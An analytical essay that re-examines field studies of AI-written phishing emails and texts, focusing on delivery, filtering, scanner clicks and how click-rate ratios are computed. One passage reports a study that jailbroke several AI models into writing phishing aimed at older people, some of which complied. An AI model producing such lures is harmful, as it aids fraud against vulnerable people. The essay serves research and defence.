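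- They can count a missing reply as "not friendly". A phishing study would count every undelivered lure as a failure and report clicks per email sent. This keeps the random assignment intact and gives a well-defined answer, though the answer combines delivery with persuasion.

When researchers cannot see where a message landed, comparing clicks only among people who opened it can bias the results, because the assigned lure also affects who opens it. Opens are also hard to measure. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2026), in *Navigating the mismeasurement of intermediary variables in message-based experiments*, explain that researchers usually detect opens with a tiny invisible image, which many people's software blocks. A missing open could therefore mean that the lure went to junk, sat unread in the inbox, or was read without being detected. They show that researchers can still put limits on the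 effect among people whose software doesn't block the image, but that group may not represent everyone who received a lure.

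## What did the large studies inside organisations measure?

Three research teams have sent AI-written phishing emails to staff across whole organisations and documented how they delivered them. Bethany et al. and Czybik et al. each worked with a university. Weinz, Zannone et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, ran simulations at three companies in Central Europe: a hospitality business with up to 250 employees, a financial firm with about 1,500, and a manufacturer with more than 30,000.

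Much of the apparent conflict between the results comes from differences in what the teams compared and how they counted. Czybik and colleagues concluded that AI-written spear phishing almost triples the click rate of generic phishing. Bethany and colleagues found that AI did about as well as a professional writer. Weinz and colleagues tested an AI-written lure against one they had written themselves. The AI-written lure attracted ten times as many clicks per email at the financial firm, but only about half as many at the manufacturer.

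### What the teams compared

Czybik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI can personalise phishing well enough to raise the click rate. They searched the web for 7,741 staff addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these people, open models small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware summarised the search results, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote an email, for about three cents per email. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 people using the same kind of information and the same senders, with a limit of seven minutes per email.

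The remaining 4,331 people received one of two generic emails. One was a password-reset notice that followed a template from the university's earlier phishing training. The other was a staff survey invitation, which the researchers picked from three drafts by GPT-4o, a commercial model.

The personalised emails therefore differed from the generic ones in more than personalisation. They came from different models and senders, and most were about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations. The two generic emails differed in topic as well as author, so their click rates are weak evidence of whether AI or a person writes better generic lures.

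Weinz and colleagues have the same difficulty. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each company's public posts and press releases into an invitation to a staff survey, while the lure they wrote themselves told recipients that their account was blocked. People have much more reason to respond to a blocked account than to a survey, and the researchers declined to test the difference statistically because the emails had so little in common. They did test two versions of the blocked-account lure against each other, one with a button and one with a QR code. Across the three companies, 8.0% of the people who opened the button version visited the linked page, compared with 7.8% of those who opened the QR code version.

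Only Bethany and colleagues compared AI and human emails on the same topics. GPT-4 and the communications professional each wrote a request from the recipient's supervisor, a message about a current event, and a job offer from an unfamiliar colleague.

An early version of their paper covers eleven months of the university's monthly phishing tests in 2023, in which people wrote the October lures and GPT-4 wrote the November ones. Among staff who received an email in their supervisor's name, 7.73% entered data after a human-written lure and 10.00% after an AI-written one. But the October email asked for pictures for a presentation, while the November emails asked for ideas for a holiday event. The university had also assigned training to the staff who entered data in October. When human and AI lures later covered the same topic, the figures were 10.64% for the human-written lures and 11.07%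 for the AI-written ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### How the lures reached staff

Czybik and colleagues whitelisted their server but still call their results a "conservative lower bound" on the effectiveness of personalised attacks. They argue that real attackers could use stronger models and would not announce a phishing exercise beforehand. Many of the staff had also received earlier training.

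These are good reasons to think people might click more often on a real attacker's emails. But they all concern the reader, and the whitelist can only have raised the click rates. The measured rates are a lower bound on an outside attacker's click rate per email sent only if the filter would have let nearly every email through. The researchers' own filter test suggests that it would have, at least at that university.

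Weinz and colleagues used different delivery routes at different companies. The financial firm and the manufacturer already ran Microsoft's phishing simulator, and the researchers sent their lures through it. The hospitality business had never run a phishing simulation, so the researchers set up their own server with GoPhish, an open-source program for phishing tests. Gmail sent the trial messages to junk, and other providers blocked them completely. The hospitality business then allowlisted the sender.

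Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about dangerous websites, also blocked the fake login page built for the hospitality business. The researchers reported the page as harmless, and Google lifted the block within a day. Two defences had therefore interfered with the campaign before it started, and neither affects the published click rates. A real attacker might have found a way round both, but the experiment can't show how often.

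Inbox conditions also differed. At the financial firm and the manufacturer, a banner marked the email as coming from outside the company. The hospitality business doesn't use such banners. It also had to add the sender to a trusted list so that Outlook would display the emails' images, which GoPhish needed to count who had opened them. These settings could account for part of any difference between the companies' click rates.

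At the university that worked with Bethany and colleagues, the simulation system bypassed the filters altogether. This is easier to defend because the lures appeared to come from internal addresses, imitating an attack that begins after someone has taken over an employee's account. Such an attacker sends genuine internal mail, which comes from a sender with a good reputation, passes authentication because the domain is real, and does not carry the "[EXTERNAL]" tag that the university adds to outside mail. Bypassing the filters for outside mail therefore removes fewer of the obstacles this attacker would face.

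The same features make the results a poor guide to attacks from outside. Bethany and colleagues surveyed staff who had entered data, and 34 of the 463 replied. Their average agreement that the internal address had influenced their decision to trust the email was 4.77, on a scale where 5 means "strongly agree". The average for urgency was 3.43. Several said they had checked the address and found nothing wrong with it, but an outside sender would usually fail that check.

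Even for lateral phishing, bypassing the filter only approximates a real attack. An organisation can scan internal mail for malicious links and delete a lure from every mailbox once someone reports it. The click rate also doesn't reflect the work of first taking over an account.

The result for the supervisor lure doesn't account for the work of taking over many accounts. More than 3,000 people received an email in the name of their own supervisor, and about 21.5% of them clicked. The study included fewer than seven employees per supervisor, so an attacker who controls one supervisor's account could expect to send this lure convincingly to about seven people and get one or two clicks. The job offer is a more realistic test of a mass mailing from a single stolen account, because it doesn't depend on the recipient knowing the sender. Fewer than 5% of recipients clicked on it.

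### Clicks per email sent and per email accepted

Czybik and colleagues write that they calculated click rates as a share of delivered (that is, accepted) emails, but the 10.0% rate for the AI's personalised lures is a share of emails sent.

| Arm | Sent | Accepted | Clicks | Published rate | Clicks per email sent | Clicks per email accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
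| Personalised, human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The published click rate of 10.0% for the AI's personalised lures doesn't match the paper's breakdown. The breakdown groups recipients by how much public information the AI had about them. The three groups clicked on 12.7%, 12.1% and 6.3% of accepted emails, for a combined rate of 10.4%. The version Czybik and colleagues published in the USENIX Security Symposium proceedings in August 2026 still gives 10.0%, alongside 3.9% for generic phishing and 24.2% for emails personalised by a human.

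The slip is small and slightly understates how well the AI did. It has a larger effect on the ratio between personalised and generic phishing, which most readers will remember. The same data support several different ratios:

| Numerator | Denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI personalised, per email sent | All generic, per email sent | 3.0 |
| AI and human personalised, per email accepted | All generic, per email accepted | 2.7 |
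| AI personalised, per email accepted | All generic, per email accepted | 2.6 |
| AI personalised, per email sent | All generic, per email accepted | 2.5 |
| AI personalised, per email sent | Human generic, per email accepted | 2.4 |

The paper's headline ratio of 2.74 matches the second row, so it appears to include the 99 accepted emails that a researcher wrote by hand, which had more than twice the click rate of the AI's emails. Without them the ratio is 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, describes AI-generated phishing as three times as effective as generic phishing in its summary but gives a factor of 2.4 in the text. Readers could easily mistake these figures for different findings. The best figure for the comparison the paper describes is 2.6, because it uses the same denominator throughout and counts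 only emails that the AI wrote.

### Comparing similar people

A more serious problem with all of these ratios is that only people who had public information about them received personalised emails, while most of the generic emails went to people who had none. The researchers did not form these two groups at random, so the groups might respond differently even to the same email.

Czybik and colleagues anticipated this and randomly chose 600 people with public information to receive a generic email. Half received the AI-written one and half the human-written one. A table in the paper's appendix reports the results for these 600 people separately.

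| Recipients | Lure | Sent | Accepted | Clicks | Clicks per email accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With public information | Personalised, AI | 3,310 | 3,177 (96.0%) | 330 | 10.4% |
| With public information | Personalised, human | 100 | 99 (99.0%) | 24 | 24.2% |
| With public information | Generic, AI | 300 | 264 (88.0%) | 18 | 6.8% |
| With public information | Generic, human | 300 | 283 (94.3%) | 14 | 4.9% |
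| Without public information | Generic, AI | 1,865 | 1,471 (78.9%) | 47 | 3.2% |
| Without public information | Generic, human | 1,866 | 1,635 (87.6%) | 65 | 4.0% |

Acceptance rates varied a lot, considering that the study had whitelisted its server. Out-of-date addresses probably explain part of this. The researchers collected some addresses from the web and constructed others from common names. An address that leads to no information online is more likely to be dead, which would explain why servers accepted 91% of the generic emails to people with public information but only 83% of those to people without.

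Servers accepted the generic AI-written email less often than the generic human-written one, by 9 percentage points among people without public information and by 6 points among people with it. Dead addresses can't easily explain this gap, because the researchers assigned the two emails at random.

The team may have sent the two emails on different days or from different domains. Another part of the mail system may also have rejected one of them more often, since other systems that handle a message don't necessarily follow the spam filter's whitelist. The published counts can't show what caused the gap, which is visible only because the team reported acceptance separately for each arm.

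The click rates in the last column change the main result. People with public information clicked on 5.9% of the generic emails that their servers accepted, compared with 3.6% for people without it, perhaps because more people in the first group were actively using their accounts. Comparing the personalised emails with all the generic ones therefore overstates the effect of personalisation, because it includes this difference between the recipients.

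Comparing only people with public information avoids this. In that group, 10.4% of those sent the AI's personalised emails clicked, compared with 5.9% of those sent the generic ones, a ratio of 1.8. Because the generic figure is based on only 32 clicks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.5. Czybik and colleagues write that an attacker can achieve the 2.74-fold increase "for users with public information", but that figure is above the interval.

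Personalisation still helps on this evidence, and an attacker would probably pay three cents an email for 80% more clicks. But "almost triples" overstates the effect of personalising an email to a given person.

The ratio also depends on the single generic email used as the baseline. In two training campaigns at the same university in 2024, fake password notices drew clicks from 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of non-academic staff. The AI's 10.4% would be only 1.5 times the higher rate, although this isn't a proper comparison because the staff and the year were different.

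The AI's personalised emails got fewer clicks from people with the most public information (6.3%) than from those with the least (12.7%). Generic emails got 5.5% in both groups. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details, which probably made the emails less convincing. People with a large public profile might also be more careful. The equal click rates on generic emails are only weak evidence against this, because each is based on ten clicks.

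### AI against human writers

The matched experiment by Bethany and colleagues is the best evidence from these studies on whether AI writes more effective lures than people do. The figures in the table are shares of recipients.

| Topic | Writer | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from supervisor | Human | 1,541 | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Request from supervisor | AI | 1,490 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
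| Current event | Human | 1,591 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Current event | AI | 1,479 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Human | 1,520 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Job offer | AI | 1,508 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| All | Human | 4,652 | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| All | AI | 4,477 | 12.2% | 5.4% |

Overall, the AI's click rate was 1.2 percentage points higher. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant, but its test statistic of 1.84 corresponds to a probability of about 7% in a two-sided test, above the usual 5% threshold. The data are compatible with anything from no difference to an AI advantage of about 2.5 points.

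The AI did clearly better on the current event, a solar eclipse, but this result comes from one pair of emails. The experiment had enough recipients, in the thousands, to show that one email attracted more clicks than the other, but too few emails to show that GPT-4 generally writes better lures about current events. The same professional might have done better on another attempt.

Topic and apparent sender affected clicks far more than the author did. The supervisor's request received more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, whoever wrote the emails. The other two studies let the topic vary along with the author, so readers can easily mistake one effect for the other.

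These rates use recipients as the denominator. Elsewhere in the paper, Bethany and colleagues describe the same 9,129 emails as delivered, so they appear to assume that every email sent arrived. That is reasonable for an internal address list and a system that bypasses filtering, but it would hide any small difference in delivery between the arms.

In the comparison of human and AI spear phishing by Czybik and colleagues, by contrast, the researcher's personalised emails received more than twice as many clicks as the AI's, with recipients drawn at random from the same pool. But one phishing expert wrote all of the researcher's emails. They received 24 clicks on 99 emails, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the click rate of about 17% to 34%.

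The two findings are compatible. Bethany and colleagues compared GPT-4, a leading model at the time, with a communications professional, and neither wrote a separate email for each recipient. Czybik and colleagues compared much smaller models with a specialist on a task that required judgement about individual people. In their small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than the local models did. Newer models would probably narrow the gap with the specialist, but no click data from this study can confirm that.

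Weinz and colleagues show how much the same method can vary between organisations. This table omits the QR-code version of their lure.

| Company | Lure | Sent | Opened | Clicks | Clicks per email sent | Clicks per email opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitality | Blocked account, researchers | 21 | 9 | 2 | 9.5% | 22.2% |
| Hospitality | Survey, AI | 18 | 12 | 8 | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| Finance | Blocked account, researchers | 567 | 312 | 12 | 2.1% | 3.8% |
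| Finance | Survey, AI | 589 | 397 | 125 | 21.2% | 31.5% |
| Manufacturing | Blocked account, researchers | 17,751 | 11,538 | 936 | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| Manufacturing | Survey, AI | 17,753 | 11,025 | 499 | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The hospitality business is too small to support any conclusion. At the financial firm, the AI's email did far better than the lure Weinz and colleagues wrote themselves. They suggest this may be because their lure asked staff to set up multi-factor authentication, which made little sense to people who probably had it already. At the manufacturer, the researchers suspect that a single email about company news had little appeal for a large and varied international workforce.

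The manufacturer received 97% of the emails in the table, so the combined result for all the companies, in which the AI's lure does worse, is essentially the manufacturer's result.

Weinz and colleagues divide clicks by emails opened, because they want to know what people do after reading a message. They say this is a question about content, and their measure suits that question better than it suits a claim about whole attacks. The measure leaves out any effect the lure has on whether people open the email. At the financial firm, staff opened 67% of the AI's emails and 55% of the researchers' own, so the AI's advantage in clicks falls from tenfold per email sent to eightfold per email opened. The paper doesn't report how many emails were accepted, so readers can't tell how many of the unopened ones failed to arrive.

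### After the click

Czybik and colleagues recorded nothing after the click, which led to a page with training material. The other two teams also counted how many people submitted data on the linked page, without keeping what they typed. These counts give some idea of whether a click on an AI-written lure is as useful to an attacker as a click on a human-written one.

When the topics were matched in the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, 44% of the people who clicked entered data, and this rate was the same for both writers. The topic again made a large difference. About half of those who clicked on the supervisor's request entered data, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer.

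When the lures covered different topics, people who clicked on the AI's lure were less likely to submit a password. At the manufacturer, 49% of the people who clicked on the AI's survey invitation submitted one, compared with 57% for the blocked-account lure. At the financial firm the figures were 47% and 75%, though the 75% comes from only 12 clicks. Weinz and colleagues note that people who click on a survey may not expect to log in. A password page makes more sense after an email about a blocked account.

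Staff also reported the AI's survey invitations less often than the blocked-account emails. At the financial firm they reported 31% of the invitations and 43% of the blocked-account emails, and at the manufacturer 9% and 17%. The manufacturer's staff clicked on the AI's survey about half as often as on the blocked-account lure, but in a real attack the lower reporting rate might have left the survey in their inboxes for longer.

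## What happened in studies that sent lures through ordinary email providers?

Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard University, has led three studies that sent AI-written lures to volunteers' own email accounts. The published reports don't mention allowlisting, so the volunteers' spam filters could presumably still block a lure, as they could in a real attack. But the researchers could not see into the volunteers' mailboxes and did not report how many emails reached an inbox in any of the studies.

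The first two studies used GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the lures, and both models are now old. Lures written by current models might well get more clicks, but their delivery would be just as uncertain.

### Why the 2023 click rates are ranges

The first study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), sent one of four versions of a Starbucks gift card offer to each of 112 people at one university. The control group received a phishing email already in circulation. GPT-4 wrote the second version. For the third, the researchers followed the V-Triad, a set of expert rules for making a phishing email credible and relevant, and for the fourth they combined GPT-4 with those rules. They randomly assigned about 28 people to each version, and after three days they resent the email to anyone who had not clicked.

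Only 77 of the 112 volunteers answered the follow-up emails, although all 112 had said they wanted the reward. The researchers suspected that the others rarely checked their email, so they calculated each click rate twice. The lower rate is based on all volunteers, and the higher one only on active volunteers, meaning those who either clicked or answered a later survey about why they had not.

| Email | Clicked, all volunteers | Clicked, active volunteers | Implied share active |
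|---|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email (control) | 19% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% | 68% |
| Expert rules | 69% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-4 with expert rules | 43% | 81% | 53% |

The last column follows from the other two, since both rates count the same clicks.

Which email did best depends on whether all volunteers are counted or only the active ones. Heiding and colleagues concluded that the combined email did almost as well as the expert one, or better. That is true among active volunteers, but among all volunteers the combined email trailed by 26 percentage points. Comparing all volunteers is safer because it keeps the random assignment intact.

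The higher rates are probably inflated, because everyone who clicked counted as active, while volunteers who read the lure but ignored both it and the survey dropped out of the calculation. The true rate among people who saw the lure could still be higher, though, because someone whose lure went to junk could answer the survey and count as having resisted it.

The uneven activity is hard to explain. Random assignment should have spread people who rarely check their email fairly evenly, but about 87% of the expert group was active and only 53% of the combined group. Chance could produce such a gap in groups this small, and filtering might also have contributed. Each group received a single email, and all but 11 volunteers used a university address, so one filtering decision by the university's mail system could have affected most of a group. However, a junked lure would not explain why people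 also failed to answer the survey, unless the filter junked that too.

The researchers took steps to avoid spam filters and used the same sender for all four emails, so they argue that suspicion about the sender had little effect on the differences between groups. The same reasoning applies to sender reputation, but not to filters that examine content, because the emails differed in text and design. Delivery of the control email is the most doubtful, since it was a phishing message already in circulation and a filter may have matched it to known phishing. If some of the control emails went to junk folders, the study overstates how much more persuasive GPT-4's email was.

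### The softened control email

For the second study, in 2024, Heiding and colleagues built a tool that automated most of the work. The study had 101 volunteers in four groups. For two of the groups, GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write a personalised email. One of these groups received the emails unedited. For the other, the researchers could correct the AI's research or writing before sending the email. The third group all received the same email, written by human experts, and the control group received modified spam.

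The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI, unedited | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The researchers describe the AI as performing on par with human experts. The rates are almost identical, but with groups this small the AI could be better or worse by nearly 28 percentage points. A formatting mistake adds to the uncertainty. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link accidentally extended over the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the other 13 (38%). The mistake may have drawn attention to the link or made it easier to click by accident, but the difference could also be chance.

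The AI's unedited emails received 4.7 times as many clicks per person as the control group's email, which makes this comparison look much more decisive. But the ratio depends on the control email, which began as ordinary spam that the researchers softened until every email client they tested accepted it.

The original spam would have lost some messages to filters, and the softened version presumably lost fewer. The study's results for ordinary spam therefore include deliveries that the original would not have achieved, so they understate the AI's advantage per email sent.

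Softening also changed what people read. It could have raised the click rate by making the email less suspicious, or lowered it by removing whatever made the original tempting. The final control email advertised a $320 research workshop, while the expert email and the published example of an AI email invited people to join research projects. The workshop was to start in February 2024, but the other two emails gave application deadlines in November 2024. Unless the researchers sent the control email much earlier, its recipients saw an offer that had expired months before. An unusually weak control email would make the AI's advantage look too large.

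The net effect depends on how often the original spam would have reached the inbox and how many of the people who saw it would have clicked. Nobody measured either number, so the table below uses invented values for both and assumes that all the AI's emails arrived.

| Original spam reaching the inbox | Click rate once there | Clicks per email sent | AI's advantage among messages that arrive | AI's advantage per email sent |
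|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 3.6% | 4.5 times | 15 times |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 1.8 times | 6 times |
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 1.8 times | 3 times |

In the first row, the study's ratio of 4.7 is about right for persuasion but far too low for a whole attack. In the second row it is too high for persuasion and too low for a whole attack, and in the third it is too high for both. The study understates the AI's advantage per email sent if fewer than 11.5% of the original spam emails sent would have been clicked, and overstates it otherwise. Ordinary spam rarely gets close to that click rate, so the study seems more likely to understate the AI's advantage in a whole attack. The direction of the error for persuasion is unknown.

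The researchers do not say how many email clients they tried in their internal tests or how many blocked the original spam, and their two accounts of the tests differ. The 2024 paper says that many clients blocked the spam, often because it contained text or links that people had reported before. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) write that clients blocked it only "sometimes", because of suspicious text, and that the researchers had copied only the text of the spam and used their own harmless links. Softening the email did less to help it arrive if blocking was occasional, and the blocked tests are weaker evidence of how filters treat the writing if the old links were partly to blame.

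Neither version explains whether "accepted" meant that the email reached the inbox. The researchers again took general steps to avoid spam filters, but the control email is the only one they describe rewriting for this purpose. Some of the AI's emails may therefore have gone to junk.

### The volunteers who showed no activity

The click rates put an upper limit on how many AI emails could have gone missing. If each recorded click came from a recipient, then recipients saw at least 54% of the AI's unedited emails. For the control group, that minimum is only 12%, so most of the uncertainty about delivery concerns the control group.

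Heiding and colleagues report that only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any activity, which the researchers define as clicking or claiming the study's reward within a week. Since 44 people clicked, only 16 of the other 57 claimed the reward. The remaining 41 gave no sign of having read anything. They may have ignored the lure or never received it in their inbox. The researchers also suggest that some were not checking their email regularly, in which case the click rates among people who saw a lure were higher than the published ones.

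The paper does not report how many inactive volunteers were in each group. At least seven must have been in the control group, because only 34 people in the other three groups did not click. There could have been as many as 23, if everyone in the control group who did not click was inactive. The click rate among active members of the control group therefore lies between 16% and 100%. A rate near 100% is implausible, but the published totals do not rule it out.

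The volunteers' own explanations are better evidence that the writing mattered. About 40% of those who answered the survey in the two AI groups said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. Much of the AI's advantage over the control email therefore probably came from persuasion, although the study cannot show how much. Neither the paper's economic model, which uses the measured click rates, nor its test of AI models as phishing detectors provides the missing delivery data.

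### Twelve clicks on 268 emails

Heiding and Lermen (2025) describe the third study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, as an "end-to-end evaluation" in its title. They first tested whether six AI models would write phishing messages aimed at older people, using 40 prompts per model. Some models refused most requests, while others complied with nearly all requests of certain kinds. In a separate experiment with the news agency Reuters, they sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. They report that the emails "compromised" 11% of the volunteers.

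A post about the study, *Jailbreaking AI models to phish elderly victims*, explains the term "end-to-end". Most research on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training, stops once the model has produced harmful text. This study also measured what the text could do to people. That is useful, but it still covers only part of an attack. The study does not measure delivery, and "compromised" means only that the person clicked on a link, which led to a page explaining that the email was part of a study.

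A real scam can still fail after the victim falls for it. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes an 85-year-old volunteer who clicked on one of the study's emails. He had earlier given his card details to a real scammer, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

The study also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot measure uplift. Reuters instead cites figures from Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company whose clients send simulated phishing to their employees. In 2024, 5.8% of those emails succeeded. The 11% is the share of people who clicked on at least one of up to three emails, so it is not directly comparable. Per email, the rate was 12 out of 268, or 4.5%, slightly lower than Proofpoint's. This comparison is still rough, because the recipients were different and organisations usually exempt their own simulations from filtering.

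Heiding and Lermen also give results for each company's AI.

| AI that wrote the email | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91 | 8 | 8.8% | 4.5–16.4% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 1.2–10.1% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% | 0.8–21.8% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.8% |
| GPT | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0–10.4% |

These counts add up to 269 emails, one more than the stated total. The intervals use the Wilson method, which gives a meaningful range even when there are no clicks.

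The paper describes Meta's models as the most successful, but Reuters cautions that the study was not designed to compare the AIs. Reporters generated several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive people, so the results depend on both the reporters' choices and the models' abilities. The numbers are also too small to rank the models. DeepSeek's upper limit of 8.8% equals the rate that Meta's emails achieved.

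Delivery makes the zeros even harder to interpret. DeepSeek's 40 emails would have received no clicks if everyone saw them and found them unconvincing, but also if they were excellent and all went to junk. The interval in the table describes clicks per email sent. To learn how persuasive the emails were, a reader needs to know how many arrived:

| DeepSeek emails that reached an inbox | Highest click rate among them consistent with no clicks (95% Wilson limit) |
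|---|---|
| 40 | 9% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 0 | No limit |

Filtering could have stopped all 40, because only nine different emails went out across the five AIs and each AI contributed just a few. Filters often treat messages with the same text and sender alike, so junking one or two emails for most recipients could have eliminated nearly all of an AI's clicks. Five of the nine emails received at least one click, so they must have reached someone. The other four, which include everything from DeepSeek and ChatGPT, received no clicks, so the click data can't show whether they arrived.

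Reuters's detailed note on the study's methods covers the recruitment, the choice of emails and several limitations, but neither it nor the paper reports which email providers the volunteers used, whether anyone exempted the sender from spam filtering, or how many emails bounced or went to junk. Heiding and Lermen suggest that the volunteers may have been unusually cautious, because they knew they were in a study about email and received several messages within a few days. Reuters notes that choosing the most convincing emails may have raised the click rate. If some emails never reached the inbox, the results would understate how susceptible older people are to those that did.

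The 4.5% is arguably a more useful estimate of what an attacker would get per email sent, since it includes the effect of the volunteers' filters. But a criminal's emails may do worse, because the study's links led to a harmless page, so security software that examines links had nothing malicious to find.

### Text messages judged on paper

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, avoided delivery by showing 25 people printed text messages. Each person saw 12 messages personalised to them, half written by GPT-4 and half by students who had about 15 minutes to write up to four. Before learning that this was simulated phishing, participants ranked the messages from most to least likely to make them click and marked the point in the ranking above which they would intend to click.

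Participants said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students'. The difference of 6.7 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's. The topic had a clearer effect, as in the experiment by Bethany and colleagues. Participants said they would click on 38% of messages about their jobs, but on fewer than 20% of those about hobbies or social media posts.

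Because every participant saw every message intended for them, a filter could not have caused any of these differences. However, the study measured what people said they would do, with an interviewer present. Francia and colleagues state that their method does not estimate real click rates, so their 28% is not comparable with the 54% or 4.5% from the email studies.

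## What else can go wrong between sending a lure and counting a click?

Security software generates some of the clicks a phishing experiment records. Some recipients never see the email, and some who click never reach the researcher's server. These errors can occur with or without allowlisting, and most can affect AI-written and human-written lures differently.

### Scanner clicks

Security software often follows the links in an email to check where they lead. If the server records such a visit as a person's, this "scanner click" raises the click rate. According to Fortra, a security company, scanner clicks can also occur when an employee forwards or reports a simulated lure. An employee who reported the email can therefore appear to have fallen for it, and the lure that staff recognise most easily may receive the most false clicks.

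Several companies have estimated how common bot clicks are, including SoSafe, which sells phishing simulations, and Omeda, which provides email software to publishers. GlueLetter's *Bot clicks in 2026* analysed 105 million clicks on newsletter links, and StoneShot gives a figure for financial services.

| Source | Type of email | Share of recorded clicks made by software |
|---|---|---|
| SoSafe | Phishing simulations | About 8% |
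| StoneShot | Marketing in financial services | 53% |
| GlueLetter | Newsletters | 56% |
| Omeda | Publishers' newsletters and promotions, early 2026 | 87.3% |

Each company uses its own detection methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The share of clicks that come from software also depends on how many people click. If scanners open the links in 2% of emails, software accounts for 17% of clicks when people click on another 10%, and 80% when they click on only 0.5%. Phishing lures usually attract more clicks than marketing does, and many organisations exempt simulations from scanning, so SoSafe's 8% is the most relevant figure here. SoSafe says the share is well above 15% in some organisations.

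Scanning also varies by mail system. Omeda reports GlueLetter's finding that software made 80% of clicks at US educational addresses but only 6–7% at Gmail and Yahoo. Volunteer studies that recruit at universities should check for scanner clicks, especially since nobody has exempted their links from scanning.

Scanner clicks distort a comparison even if both arms receive the same number of them. Suppose each arm has 1,000 recipients, and scanners open links only for recipients who did not click.

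| Invented example | AI clicks | Human clicks | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 60 |
| 50 scanner clicks in each arm | 150 | 90 | 1.7 | 60 |
| 20 in the AI arm, 80 in the human arm | 120 | 120 | 1.0 | 0 |

If scanners add the same number of clicks to each arm, the difference in clicks between the arms stays the same but the ratio moves towards one. Unequal numbers can hide a real effect or create a false one. The numbers could differ if one arm's wording or links look more suspicious to the software, or if staff report one arm's lures more often.

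A larger sample doesn't correct for clicks added by scanners, just as it doesn't correct for uneven filtering. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent simulated phishing to 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. They acknowledge that scanners may have added clicks but argue that the large sample limits the impact. Their click rates were 7.0% for easy lures and 15.0% for hard ones, a ratio of 2.1. If scanners had added two percentage points to each rate, the true ratio would be 2.6, whatever the sample size.

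Researchers can try to filter out scanner clicks. One rule is to discard clicks that come within seconds of sending, but Omeda warns that some people click that fast and some scanners return weeks later. SoSafe and Omeda both add an invisible link and treat anything that opens it as software. SoSafe also checks the timing and source of clicks, but its system reliably catches only Microsoft's Safe Links.

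In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of phishing simulations at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. During two of the early months, a wrong setting allowed Microsoft's software to crawl some of the links, so the researchers later removed every click that came from a Microsoft network. If the software and an employee had both opened a link, the employee's click remained in the data.

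The lures with the fewest clicks also give an upper bound on the scanner clicks that the correction missed. At UC San Diego Health, two of the ten lures had click rates below 2%. If scanners treated all the lures alike, missed scanner clicks can't have added more than two percentage points to any lure's click rate.

### Opens that nobody made

Automatic opens are harder to deal with. Since September 2021, Apple's Mail Privacy Protection has loaded an email's images, including the invisible one that researchers use to detect opens, whether or not anyone reads the email. A later update to Benchmark Email's *What You Need to Know About Mail Privacy Protection (MPP)* (2022) cites a May 2025 estimate that this feature accounts for more than half of all recorded opens. Security scanners also load images, and StoneShot attributes 46% of opens in financial services to them.

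False opens don't change clicks per email sent, but they lower clicks per email opened. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) describes a phishing experiment in which 46 of the 94 people who opened an ordinary lure clicked (48.9%), compared with 32 of the 86 who opened one with a security warning (37.2%). The researchers divided by opens because some participants had not checked their inbox, which was reasonable before Apple's change. If software had opened another 50 emails in each group, the same clicks would have given rates of 32% and 24%.

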